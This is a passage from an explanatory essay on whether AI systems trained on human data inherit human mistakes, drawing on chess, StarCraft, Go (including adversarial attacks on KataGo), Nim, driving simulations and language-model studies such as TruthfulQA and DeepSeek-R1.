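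In both cases the mistakes are random, so right answers pile up while wrong ones scatter, but shared mistakes pile up too. If 101 advisers are each right 60% of the time on yes/no questions and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that a fifth of the questions contain a trap, and each adviser is right on 20% of the traps and 70% of the other questions, which still makes 60% overall. The majority then gets almost every ordinary question right and almost every trap wrong, so it scores 80%, and adding advisers won't raise that score. On the traps it does worse than any single adviser. A model that learns by averaging can therefore beat all of its teachers overall and still do worse than each of them on questions where they share a mistake.

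*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which is about language models in a mathematics competition, gives a formula for how many votes are lost when errors are correlated:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. At ρ = 0.3, eight votes are worth 2.6 independent ones, and 101 are worth only about 3.3.

For the chess test, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to continue written records of games from the website Lichess, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. Each network saw only games by players rated below a limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a rating of around 1,500, well above anyone in their data. Lowering the temperature raised the expected chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but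 by more than five in some positions. One would expect this pattern if the gain came from removing occasional blunders.

The network with the 1,500 limit did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of its training games and suggest that this is why. A player rated 1,000 may be roughly a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 2,000 player knows things that no 1,500 player does, so a vote among 1,500 players cannot supply that knowledge. The network's size is another possible explanation, since both successful networks also stopped near 1,500.

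Maia, a chess engine trained to imitate players at particular rating levels, follows a similar pattern. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that its weakest versions seem to outplay the people they imitate, while the version trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999 seems to play worse than them in all but very fast games. Zhang and colleagues say their results with averaging are not evidence of solutions beyond a human expert's reach or of new abstract reasoning, "but just denoising of errors".

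There may be other ways for an imitator to get ahead. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, accept that people outside a field often share its popular misconceptions, so a vote will not remove them. However, a model can still learn the right answer if the people who know it write about it more. With two experts, a and b, their condition is

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) · (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

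Here r_x is the reward an expert earns on question x, and g is the probability that a given training example on that question came from that expert. In words, the expert who writes more about a subject should tend to be the one who is right about it. If nine people share a mistaken belief about the law and one lawyer doesn't, the mistake outnumbers the right answer nine to one when all ten write equally often. If the lawyer writes twenty times as much as each of the others, the right answer outnumbers the mistake 20 to 9. This weighting can remove a layperson's error, but not a blind spot, which most of the specialists share too.

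Abreu and colleagues also describe models that combine facts held by different people. They tested this by asking questions that required two invented facts, when no single simulated expert knew both. A model can gain knowledge this way that none of its sources had. But the experts in this test never stated anything false, so the test does not show whether a model can overturn something that all of its sources believed.

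### Human data as a guide to exploration

A system that learns from results can correct a shared mistake only if it tries something else. In some tasks, random trial and error almost never produces a useful alternative, so human examples may widen the system's search. The best evidence for this comes from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and see only part of what the opponent is doing. A game involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

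Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical program that has learned to fight with ground units. When it first built aircraft, it would use them badly and lose more often, so its reward would push it back to ground units. It would discover that aircraft are worth having only if it carried out a long and precise sequence of actions by chance, so it would end up with a blind spot that no person taught it.

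AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then played against other versions of itself, with winning as the main reward. This second stage still used human data. AlphaStar sometimes earned extra reward for following a strategy from a human game, which DeepMind described with statistics such as the first 20 units and buildings made. Training also penalised it whenever its choices differed from those of the original imitation policy.

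The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If h(a) is the probability that the imitation policy chooses action a, and π(a) is the probability that the current policy does, one common form is

D_KL(h ‖ π) = Σₐ h(a) · log(h(a) / π(a))

Training then minimises the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss plus λ times this quantity, where λ sets how strongly the policy is pulled toward human play. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and large when the current policy has nearly abandoned something people often do. If people choose ground units 70% of the time and aircraft 30%, a policy that chooses them 80% and 20% of the time has a divergence of only 0.03, while one at 99% and 1% has a divergence of 0.78. The penalty keeps the program using aircraft long enough to learn to fly them.

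The same penalty also discourages strategies that people never use. If the program chose an entirely new kind of unit 99% of the time and kept the human proportions in the remaining 1%, the divergence would be 4.6. The new strategy would have to win enough extra games to offset the penalty. A KL penalty can therefore keep a system from developing its own blind spots while slowing its escape from the ones it shares with people.

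DeepMind measured the value of human data by training versions of AlphaStar with different amounts of it. It rated each version through matches against a fixed set of test programs, on a scale where a program that does nothing scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418.

| Use of human data | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
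| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus human strategy statistics | 1,540 |

Without human data, the program was much weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. But starting from human data achieved surprisingly little by itself. Reinforcement learning added 84 points to the imitation policy when the program was free to drift away from human play, and 464 points when the KL penalty kept it closer. If human data mainly limited a learner, the penalty should have made the program weaker.

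However, these runs used a much reduced version of the task, with one map, one of the game's three races on both sides, fewer kinds of training opponent and a limit of 10¹⁰ training steps. A program that starts from random play might need far more steps, so the score of 149 shows that human data saved a great deal of time, but not that self-play would never have succeeded. The runs in the first and third rows are also close to the paired training runs that could separate inherited errors from those caused by difficult questions, but DeepMind compared only their strength, not their mistakes.

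The full version of AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players, while an earlier version trained only to imitate people finished above 84%. AlphaStar clearly surpassed its imitation policy, but it is less clear that it surpassed the best players it learned from. DeepMind had refined the imitation policy on games by players rated above 6,200, and AlphaStar's final ratings were between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on the race.

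AlphaStar also may have kept some human habits. Its controls let it do a few things that people cannot, such as aim more precisely at off-screen locations. Vinyals and colleagues write that the program did not seem to exploit these abilities, "because of the human prior". They base this observation on a statement by a professional player who worked on the project, and they report no run that tests the cause. If they are right, AlphaStar did not use these abilities because it had learned from people who lacked them.

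### Search, results and Move 37

AlphaGo used human data at several points. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, shortly before the match with Lee Sedol. One network learned to imitate human moves from 30 million positions. A copy of it then played against earlier versions of itself, rewarded only for the result, and eventually beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. Another network learned to predict the winner by training on 30 million positions from such self-play games.

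During a match, AlphaGo chose its moves by a tree search much like AlphaGo Zero's. DeepMind used the imitation network for the prior probabilities P, which steer the search toward likely moves, because the program played worse with the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas training on results concentrates on a single best one. Human data helped because it was broad, even though the players were weaker than the program.

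Half of each value estimate, Q, in AlphaGo's search came from the forecasting network, and half came from fast games played to the end by a simpler imitation of human players. Human habits therefore still influenced AlphaGo's evaluations, but the forecasting network had learned from the results of the self-play network's games, and the search could look far enough ahead to override the initial ranking of moves.

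The famous case is move 37 in the second game against Lee, which Google, DeepMind's owner, later said a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value in the search to overcome such a low probability. As with AlphaGo Zero's formula, a tiny prior can keep a search from trying a move until it has visited familiar ones thousands of times. Once the search has tried the move, a good enough result can bring it back repeatedly. A human prior of this kind delays the discovery of a good move, and whether the program still finds it depends on how long the search runs and how well the program judges the positions it reaches.

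One such move is enough to refute the claim that starting from human data always confines a system to human habits. We can't infer from it how often AlphaGo escaped those habits, because nobody counts the good moves that a search never tried. A move's rarity among human players is also a poor sign that a system has escaped human habits. Google gave the same odds, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win of the match. Lee still found it, so people can find moves that are estimated to be very unlikely for a human. Low odds also don't show that a move is good, since most moves that people almost never play are bad.

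Move 37 was more than a curiosity because AlphaGo won the game, under rules that defined success exactly. Hassabis also sees a limit here, because he thinks true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it.

### When playing like a human is an advantage

It would be easy to conclude that a system improves as it becomes less human. Jacob and colleagues found that this is not even true within chess and Go. They took networks that imitate human players and added a tree search, with the imitation network supplying the prior probabilities. The constant c_puct, which multiplies the bonus for likely moves, then controls how closely the search follows human habits. Earlier work had shown that such a search approximately solves

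maximise Σₐ Q(a) π(a) − λ · D_KL(h ‖ π)

The search looks for the best moves but penalizes departures from the human policy, much as AlphaStar's training did. A larger c_puct increases the penalty.

With c_puct set to 2, search raised move-prediction accuracy from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated in the 1,900s, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for Go professionals. These gains are small but several times larger than the sampling error of about 0.1 points. Search also made the programs far stronger. With some settings, they won more than 90% of games against the same network without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. With c_puct at 0.5, search relied more on its own evaluations and predicted human moves less accurately than the imitation network alone.

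The likely reason is that strong players also look ahead. A network that only imitates their moves misses some of that calculation, so adding search makes it play both better and more like a human. Search improved prediction more for stronger chess players, which fits this explanation. So when someone checks a policy for inherited errors, closer agreement with people can be a sign of better play. Jacob and colleagues did not test their programs against human opponents, so they know how much stronger the programs became than the imitation networks, but not exactly how strong they were.

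In games with more than two sides, human habits can be useful for another reason. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances and move at the same time, so a good plan depends on what the others are likely to do. Jacob and colleagues built an agent for the version without messages. Its KL penalty has the two policies in the opposite order, and the best policy for a single choice then has a simple form:

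π(a) ∝ h(a) · exp(u(a) / λ)

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1, half of all people choose one action, and only 1 in 10,000 choose another. For the rare action to become as likely as the common one, its payoff must be higher by about 8.5λ. If λ is 0.1, that advantage is 0.85, nearly the whole scale. If λ is 0.001, an advantage of less than 0.01 is enough. Depending on the λ the developer chooses, the same human data can make a good action very unlikely or hardly affect it.

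With λ at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ at 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no pull toward human play, and it also predicted human moves better. A mild preference for human moves therefore made the agent stronger against programs that imitated people. Its lead was narrower against a mixed pool of programs, where it averaged 32.9% and the best rival averaged 31.3%.

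Driving is a clearer example because many of its rules are conventions, such as which side of the road to use. A program that learns to drive only among copies of itself can settle on conventions that work perfectly with those copies but badly with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained such programs in a simulator. The reward was just +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Some versions also had a KL penalty for diverging from a policy that imitated a small amount of recorded driving. The researchers then tested each program in 10,000 new scenes where every other road user repeated its recorded movements.

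| Measure | Self-play, no human data | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation of 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions that the program caused | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

With half an hour of human driving added to some 60 years of simulated experience, the program caused two thirds fewer collisions, and those that remained were less violent. Without human data, 23.3% of the collisions it caused involved a change of speed above 15 miles per hour, compared with 2.0% for a version with the penalty. The program without human data drove fast and squeezed through narrow gaps, while the versions with human data left more room and gave way at junctions. However, the versions with human data went off the road more often.

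The programs also drove much better than the imitation policies that anchored them. Cornelisse and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning corrected at least some of the imitation policies' poor driving, though they don't know how. This is the result we would expect under the second view, in which the programs learn conventions from human data and most of their skill from experience.

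The recorded cars in this test could not react, so a program that moved earlier or faster than the original driver might hit a car whose driver would have braked in real life. The test therefore partly measures how well a program fits the timing of one recorded scene, which makes it weaker evidence about blind spots. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well their results carry over to real roads.

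Even with live drivers, human behaviour would partly determine which driving is good. A winning move in Go is good even if every professional dislikes it, but a manoeuvre that would be safe among copies of one program can be dangerous among people who don't expect it. "Better" driving therefore has to mean better given what those people will do. Not every common habit is worth copying, however. If all drivers follow too closely, a program gains nothing by doing the same. The driving experiment provides little evidence about such habits, because its demonstrations came only from the self-driving car in each recorded scene, whose path the researchers chose as usually the best one available. Demonstrations from a sample of ordinary drivers would have been a harder test of whether a KL penalty passes on people's mistakes along with their conventions.

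## The case that every training method leaves blind spots of its own

On this third view, changing the training method mostly exchanges one set of blind spots for another. Removing human data removes one source of mistakes and leaves the others in place. In self-play, a system learns to correct an error only if its opponent exploits that error, and the opponent is a copy that probably makes the same one. Some positions never come up because both copies avoid them. Training on human data also leaves blind spots. The image-recognition networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested, for example, learned from human labels and still made mistakes of their own.

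There is a serious argument that self-play should do better than this, because each copy should learn to attack the other's weaknesses and then to defend against those attacks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) notes that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and tests how far this holds in practice on KataGo, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero.

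### How a weak player beats KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary started from random play and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones that searched more.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo's network to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, the new adversary exploited a much deeper weakness.

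In Go, a player captures an opponent's group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that closes into a ring around some of the adversary's stones, then captures the whole ring. A human player would see the danger in time to respond. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

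The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one simulation in the search), a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs whom KataGo would normally beat easily, a cycle that Elo ratings can't describe.

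To see what the network gets wrong, Wang and colleagues compared its internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activity was similar in the earlier layers and then diverged sharply in a few places, so the ring itself seems to matter. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network estimates a group's safety by a local method that fails on larger groups. For example, a network might pass a running count of empty neighboring points from stone to stone. The count would be correct along a line of stones, but on a ring it could return to its starting point and include the same points twice. That would explain the overconfidence, but it is still a hypothesis.

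Other Go programs share this weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should have won none. People can also use the method unaided. Kellin Pelrine, whom *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) describes as an amateur, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

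### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the patched program, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a circular group.

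Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own patch, which by then had had far more training. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. The third was a Go program they built on a different kind of network, a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each of the resulting programs.

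| Defended program | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Patched KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Patched KataGo, May 2024 | Circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Circular group, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
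| KataGo after nine rounds | The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the 65% in the first row falls to 27% at 65,536 visits. The defences also worked well against attacks the programs had already faced. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. But it seems to have learned each variant separately. The new attacks differed in the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person.

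In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to recapture one. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier board position. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks such forbidden moves.

Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from nearby points, whereas a transformer can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues used the vision transformer to test whether local processing caused the weakness. They trained it entirely on its own self-play games, and it reached roughly the level of the best human players. It still lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it.

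Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would fix the problem. Of the two remaining explanations, self-play and deep learning in general, they lean towards self-play, because a program that only plays an equal with the same habits has little incentive to explore. However, the patched versions of KataGo had trained on many circular groups and still failed on new ones, which suggests that the networks also generalise poorly from their training examples. Training the same network against a varied population of opponents would help separate the two explanations. Tseng and colleagues propose such methods but do not test them.

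It is also unclear whether training on human games would have prevented the problem, because large rings are probably rare in those games too. People cope with rings because they can count the empty points around a group of any shape.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, and its training included positions from two of the new attacks. Defending against a known attack takes fairly little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training against enough varied attacks might eventually make a program safe, but none of the defences Tseng and colleagues tried achieved this.

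### Nim, where the right answer is known

Nobody knows the best move in most Go positions, so these researchers could expose errors only by winning games. In Nim, a tester can grade every move. Two players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing any number of counters from it, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position.

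The winning rule depends on parity, which is whether a number is odd or even. Write each heap as a sum of eights, fours, twos and ones, using each at most once, then count how many heaps contain each. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the result is:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
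| Total | 1 (odd) | 2 (even) | 1 (odd) | 5 (odd) |

If every total is even, the player to move will lose against correct play. If any total is odd, some move makes them all even, and that move wins. To win here, the player must take from the heap of 9, the only heap that contains an eight. Taking seven counters leaves 2 in that heap and makes the totals 0, 2, 2 and 4.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim and tested it on a position where its network put 97.4% of its probability on taking eight counters, a losing move. After more than four million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times (0.00021% of simulations). A network that has never seen a human game can therefore still steer the search away from a good move.

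The program was worse at telling winning positions from losing ones when the game had more heaps. With five heaps, its network was about 90% accurate; with six, a little over 60%; and with seven, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet even with seven heaps, its rating against its own earlier versions rose for much of the training. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a "champion", which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position that can arise.

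Parity is hard to learn because partial information helps so little. Someone who sees nine tenths of a Go board can usually make a fair guess at who is ahead, but in a large game of Nim, one hidden heap can make the visible ones useless for predicting the winner. Early self-play makes learning harder still, because poor players often lose from winning positions, so the network trains on winning positions labeled as losses.

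Two control experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables in the five-heap game, the program chose moves about twice as accurately. When they changed the rules so that each player owned separate heaps, which removes parity from the problem, the original kind of network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. But they did not try a wide range of networks, and the one they used was sensitive to the order of the heaps, which is irrelevant in Nim.

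Neural networks can represent the rule, at least for small games. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026), a language model wrote every weight of a small network from the rules of the game. Without any training, the network played three-heap Nim perfectly in all 512 positions. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that one restricted class of shallow networks cannot play Nim perfectly on boards of every size, but the proof doesn't cover ordinary networks, so it can't explain the failure at seven heaps.

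The winning rule was very likely in the language model's training text, since mathematicians have known it since 1901. If so, human data supplied a rule that self-play had failed to find. Many people who have never learned the rule would make the same mistakes as the program, though someone who knows it wouldn't.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, found a similar failure in Chomp. Players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. An AlphaZero-style program got the first move wrong in all 60 test games on a 9 × 10 board and all 60 on a 10 × 11 board. Showing the network several recent positions, a remedy Riis had proposed for Nim, did not help.

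Kong and colleagues improved the program by adding correct moves from an exact solver to the training signal. It then played perfectly in all 60 games on the larger board and in 34 of 60 on the smaller one. The network and search were the same as before, so wins and losses alone had probably provided too little information. On randomly generated positions from the larger board, the program still found a best move in only 29 of 35.

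### Do rare failures matter?

One objection is that circular groups and contrived Nim positions hardly ever arise in normal play. KataGo's history partly supports this. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before their attack. KataGo also remains stronger than the best players in ordinary games. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a two-stone head start. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, says Shin had five hours for the deciding game while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. It describes that game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting, so Shin does not seem to have relied on a circular group. Pelrine, by contrast, had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start.

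A failure this rare would hardly affect average results. Suppose a fatal position arises in one ordinary game in 10,000. A test match of 1,000 games would have only about a 10% chance of including it, and fixing the weakness would add less than a tenth of an Elo point against an equal opponent. But opponents who know about the position can aim for it in every game.

Serious errors also occur when nobody is looking for them. Zhou and Riis describe a game between two chess engines in which Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught program modeled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Its search still hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions, although a conventional chess engine would find it almost at once. One game doesn't show how often this happens. Kong and colleagues found more systematic evidence in Connect Four, a game that computers have solved. All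 60 games that their program played against itself contained a move that the solver did not rank as best, usually very early in the game. Some of these moves may have been harmless, because the solver ranks faster wins above slower ones. But in the game the paper examines in detail, the program repeatedly gave up a winning position. A program with far more training might do much better.

The reply therefore works best when nobody is trying to make the system fail and a rare failure does little harm. For example, a Go player who uses KataGo to review ordinary games can mostly ignore its weakness with circular groups.

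New errors also make error overlap harder to measure. In the earlier example, people got 200 of 1,000 items wrong and a model got 100 wrong, 80 of them the same, for a kappa of 0.46. Suppose a new version of the model corrects 60 of the shared errors and adds none. It shares 20 errors with people, and kappa falls to 0.11. Suppose another version corrects the same 60 but makes 60 new errors on items that people get right. It also shares 20 errors with people, but its kappa is 0. A tester who took low kappa as a sign of insight would prefer the second version, which is no more accurate than the original model.

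A superhuman program can't fully replace a true answer key either. Errors as rare as these probably made little difference to the averages that Shin and colleagues calculated with KataGo. But if a professional played a move to save a circular group, KataGo could rate the move as a waste because it would forecast no danger to the group.

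## Does later training remove errors learned from human text?

Language models start from far more human data than Go programs do, and a machine can check only part of what they learn afterwards. If models outgrow this data, its mistakes should fade wherever later training rewards correct results, but they should persist if the data sets a lasting limit.

Developers train current language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. The result is called a base model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and software checks the results. Between these stages, developers often add instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

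### Why prediction rewards common falsehoods

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss depends on what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Suppose that 70% of the texts that answer some question repeat a myth and the other 30% give the truth. A model that matches those proportions has the lowest possible average loss on the answer, 0.61. A model that gave the truth a probability of 90% would have a loss of 1.64, so further pretraining would push it back towards the myth.

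*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines imitative falsehoods as false answers that are likely in the text a model trained on. Some other false answers occur because the model failed to learn a task. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had failed to learn multiplication, not because people often wrote that answer.

The test has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model, a version of GPT-3, gave true answers to 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse, as one would expect if they are better at learning what people write. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a mid-sized GPT-3 answered that it would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest answered that you would have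 seven years of bad luck.

The 58% isn't a fair estimate of how often GPT-3 repeated myths. Lin and colleagues arrived at 437 of the questions by discarding ones that GPT-3 consistently got right, and they acknowledge that some of the remaining errors may come from odd wording. The human score also shows that the questions test popular misconceptions rather than blind spots, since one person with a web browser could avoid nearly all of them. This kind of test can't cover undiscovered blind spots, because nobody would know to write questions about them.

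TruthfulQA is a poor guide to current models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test has leaked into training data, so a model could score well by memorising the answers and still repeat myths that the test left out.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated which stage of training a bias comes from. They paired each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, with each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They trained each of the four combinations three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases.

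Each measurement compares a neutral prompt with one meant to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral prompt asks what level of resources to allocate, while the other first asks whether the level should be above 74%. The difference between the average answers gives a score from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model is biased in the same direction as people.

Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are tight and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by base and 0.028 when they grouped them by instruction data. The score for grouping by base is higher but still low, so a shared base explains only part of the pattern. The result also held for versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and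 Mistral, that outside developers had fine-tuned.

The paper concludes that biases mainly originate in pretraining. Its scores for the original models complicate that:

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

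The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The base models showed hardly any of either, and the biases appeared only after fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining left a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brought out. When they swapped the instruction data, most OLMo models kept their negative scores on the first two biases and most T5 models kept their positive ones, which supports that idea.

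A negative score means a bias opposite to the human one. OLMo was trained on human text but scored negative on two of these three measures, so a bias that starts in pretraining is not necessarily copied from human writers. The two base models differ in both architecture and training text, and either could explain why their biases differ. Instruction tuning is a form of imitation, so the experiment leaves open whether rewards for correct results would have removed the biases.

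### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

The best-known attempt to improve a language model with rewards alone is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, by reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps without showing it any worked solutions. The rewards came from fixed rules. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), they depended on whether the answer was right, which software checked by matching it to a known answer or running the code, and whether the response followed the required layout.

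The method compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage in the usual form is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1 each, those two have an advantage of 1.73 and the six wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

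During this training, R1-Zero began to check its own work and reconsider its approach. It also mixed languages, and its output was hard to read, so DeepSeek began training the full R1 model with a small set of examples designed by people. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's reasoning, says the examples fixed the form of the output and also improved performance. DeepSeek later fine-tuned R1 on about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others, then added a round of reinforcement learning in which a network trained on preferences supplied some of the rewards.

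R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, so despite its name, it did not learn from scratch as AlphaGo Zero did. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 gives some idea of what demonstrations add, but it can't show what a model retains from human text, because both models learned from the same text.

The formula for the advantage suggests which inherited errors such training can correct. Suppose a base model repeats a popular myth 90% of the time and gives the right answer the other 10%. A group of eight attempts will then include at least one right answer 57% of the time, so a reward for correct answers can often reinforce it. If people almost never write the right answer and the model produces it once in 10,000 tries, fewer than one group in 1,000 will include it. Rewards should therefore remove misconceptions far more easily than blind spots.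 Training must also cover the question to correct the error directly, so rewarding a model for solving equations doesn't directly correct its answers about knuckle-cracking.

### New solutions or likelier ones

Whether reinforcement learning can remove a blind spot thus depends partly on whether it can produce solutions that the base model practically never gives. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly using a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. To estimate it, a tester collects n attempts, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones and computes

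pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong, so the fraction C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) is the chance that k attempts drawn from the collection all fail. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53. Treating the observed 20% as the true success rate would give 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. This shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

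If a base model solves a problem on 1% of tries, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.92). Suppose reinforcement learning then raises its success rate to 60%. With only one try, the model would almost always have failed before training and would usually succeed after it. But it may not have learned anything new, because it could already produce the solution on 1% of tries.

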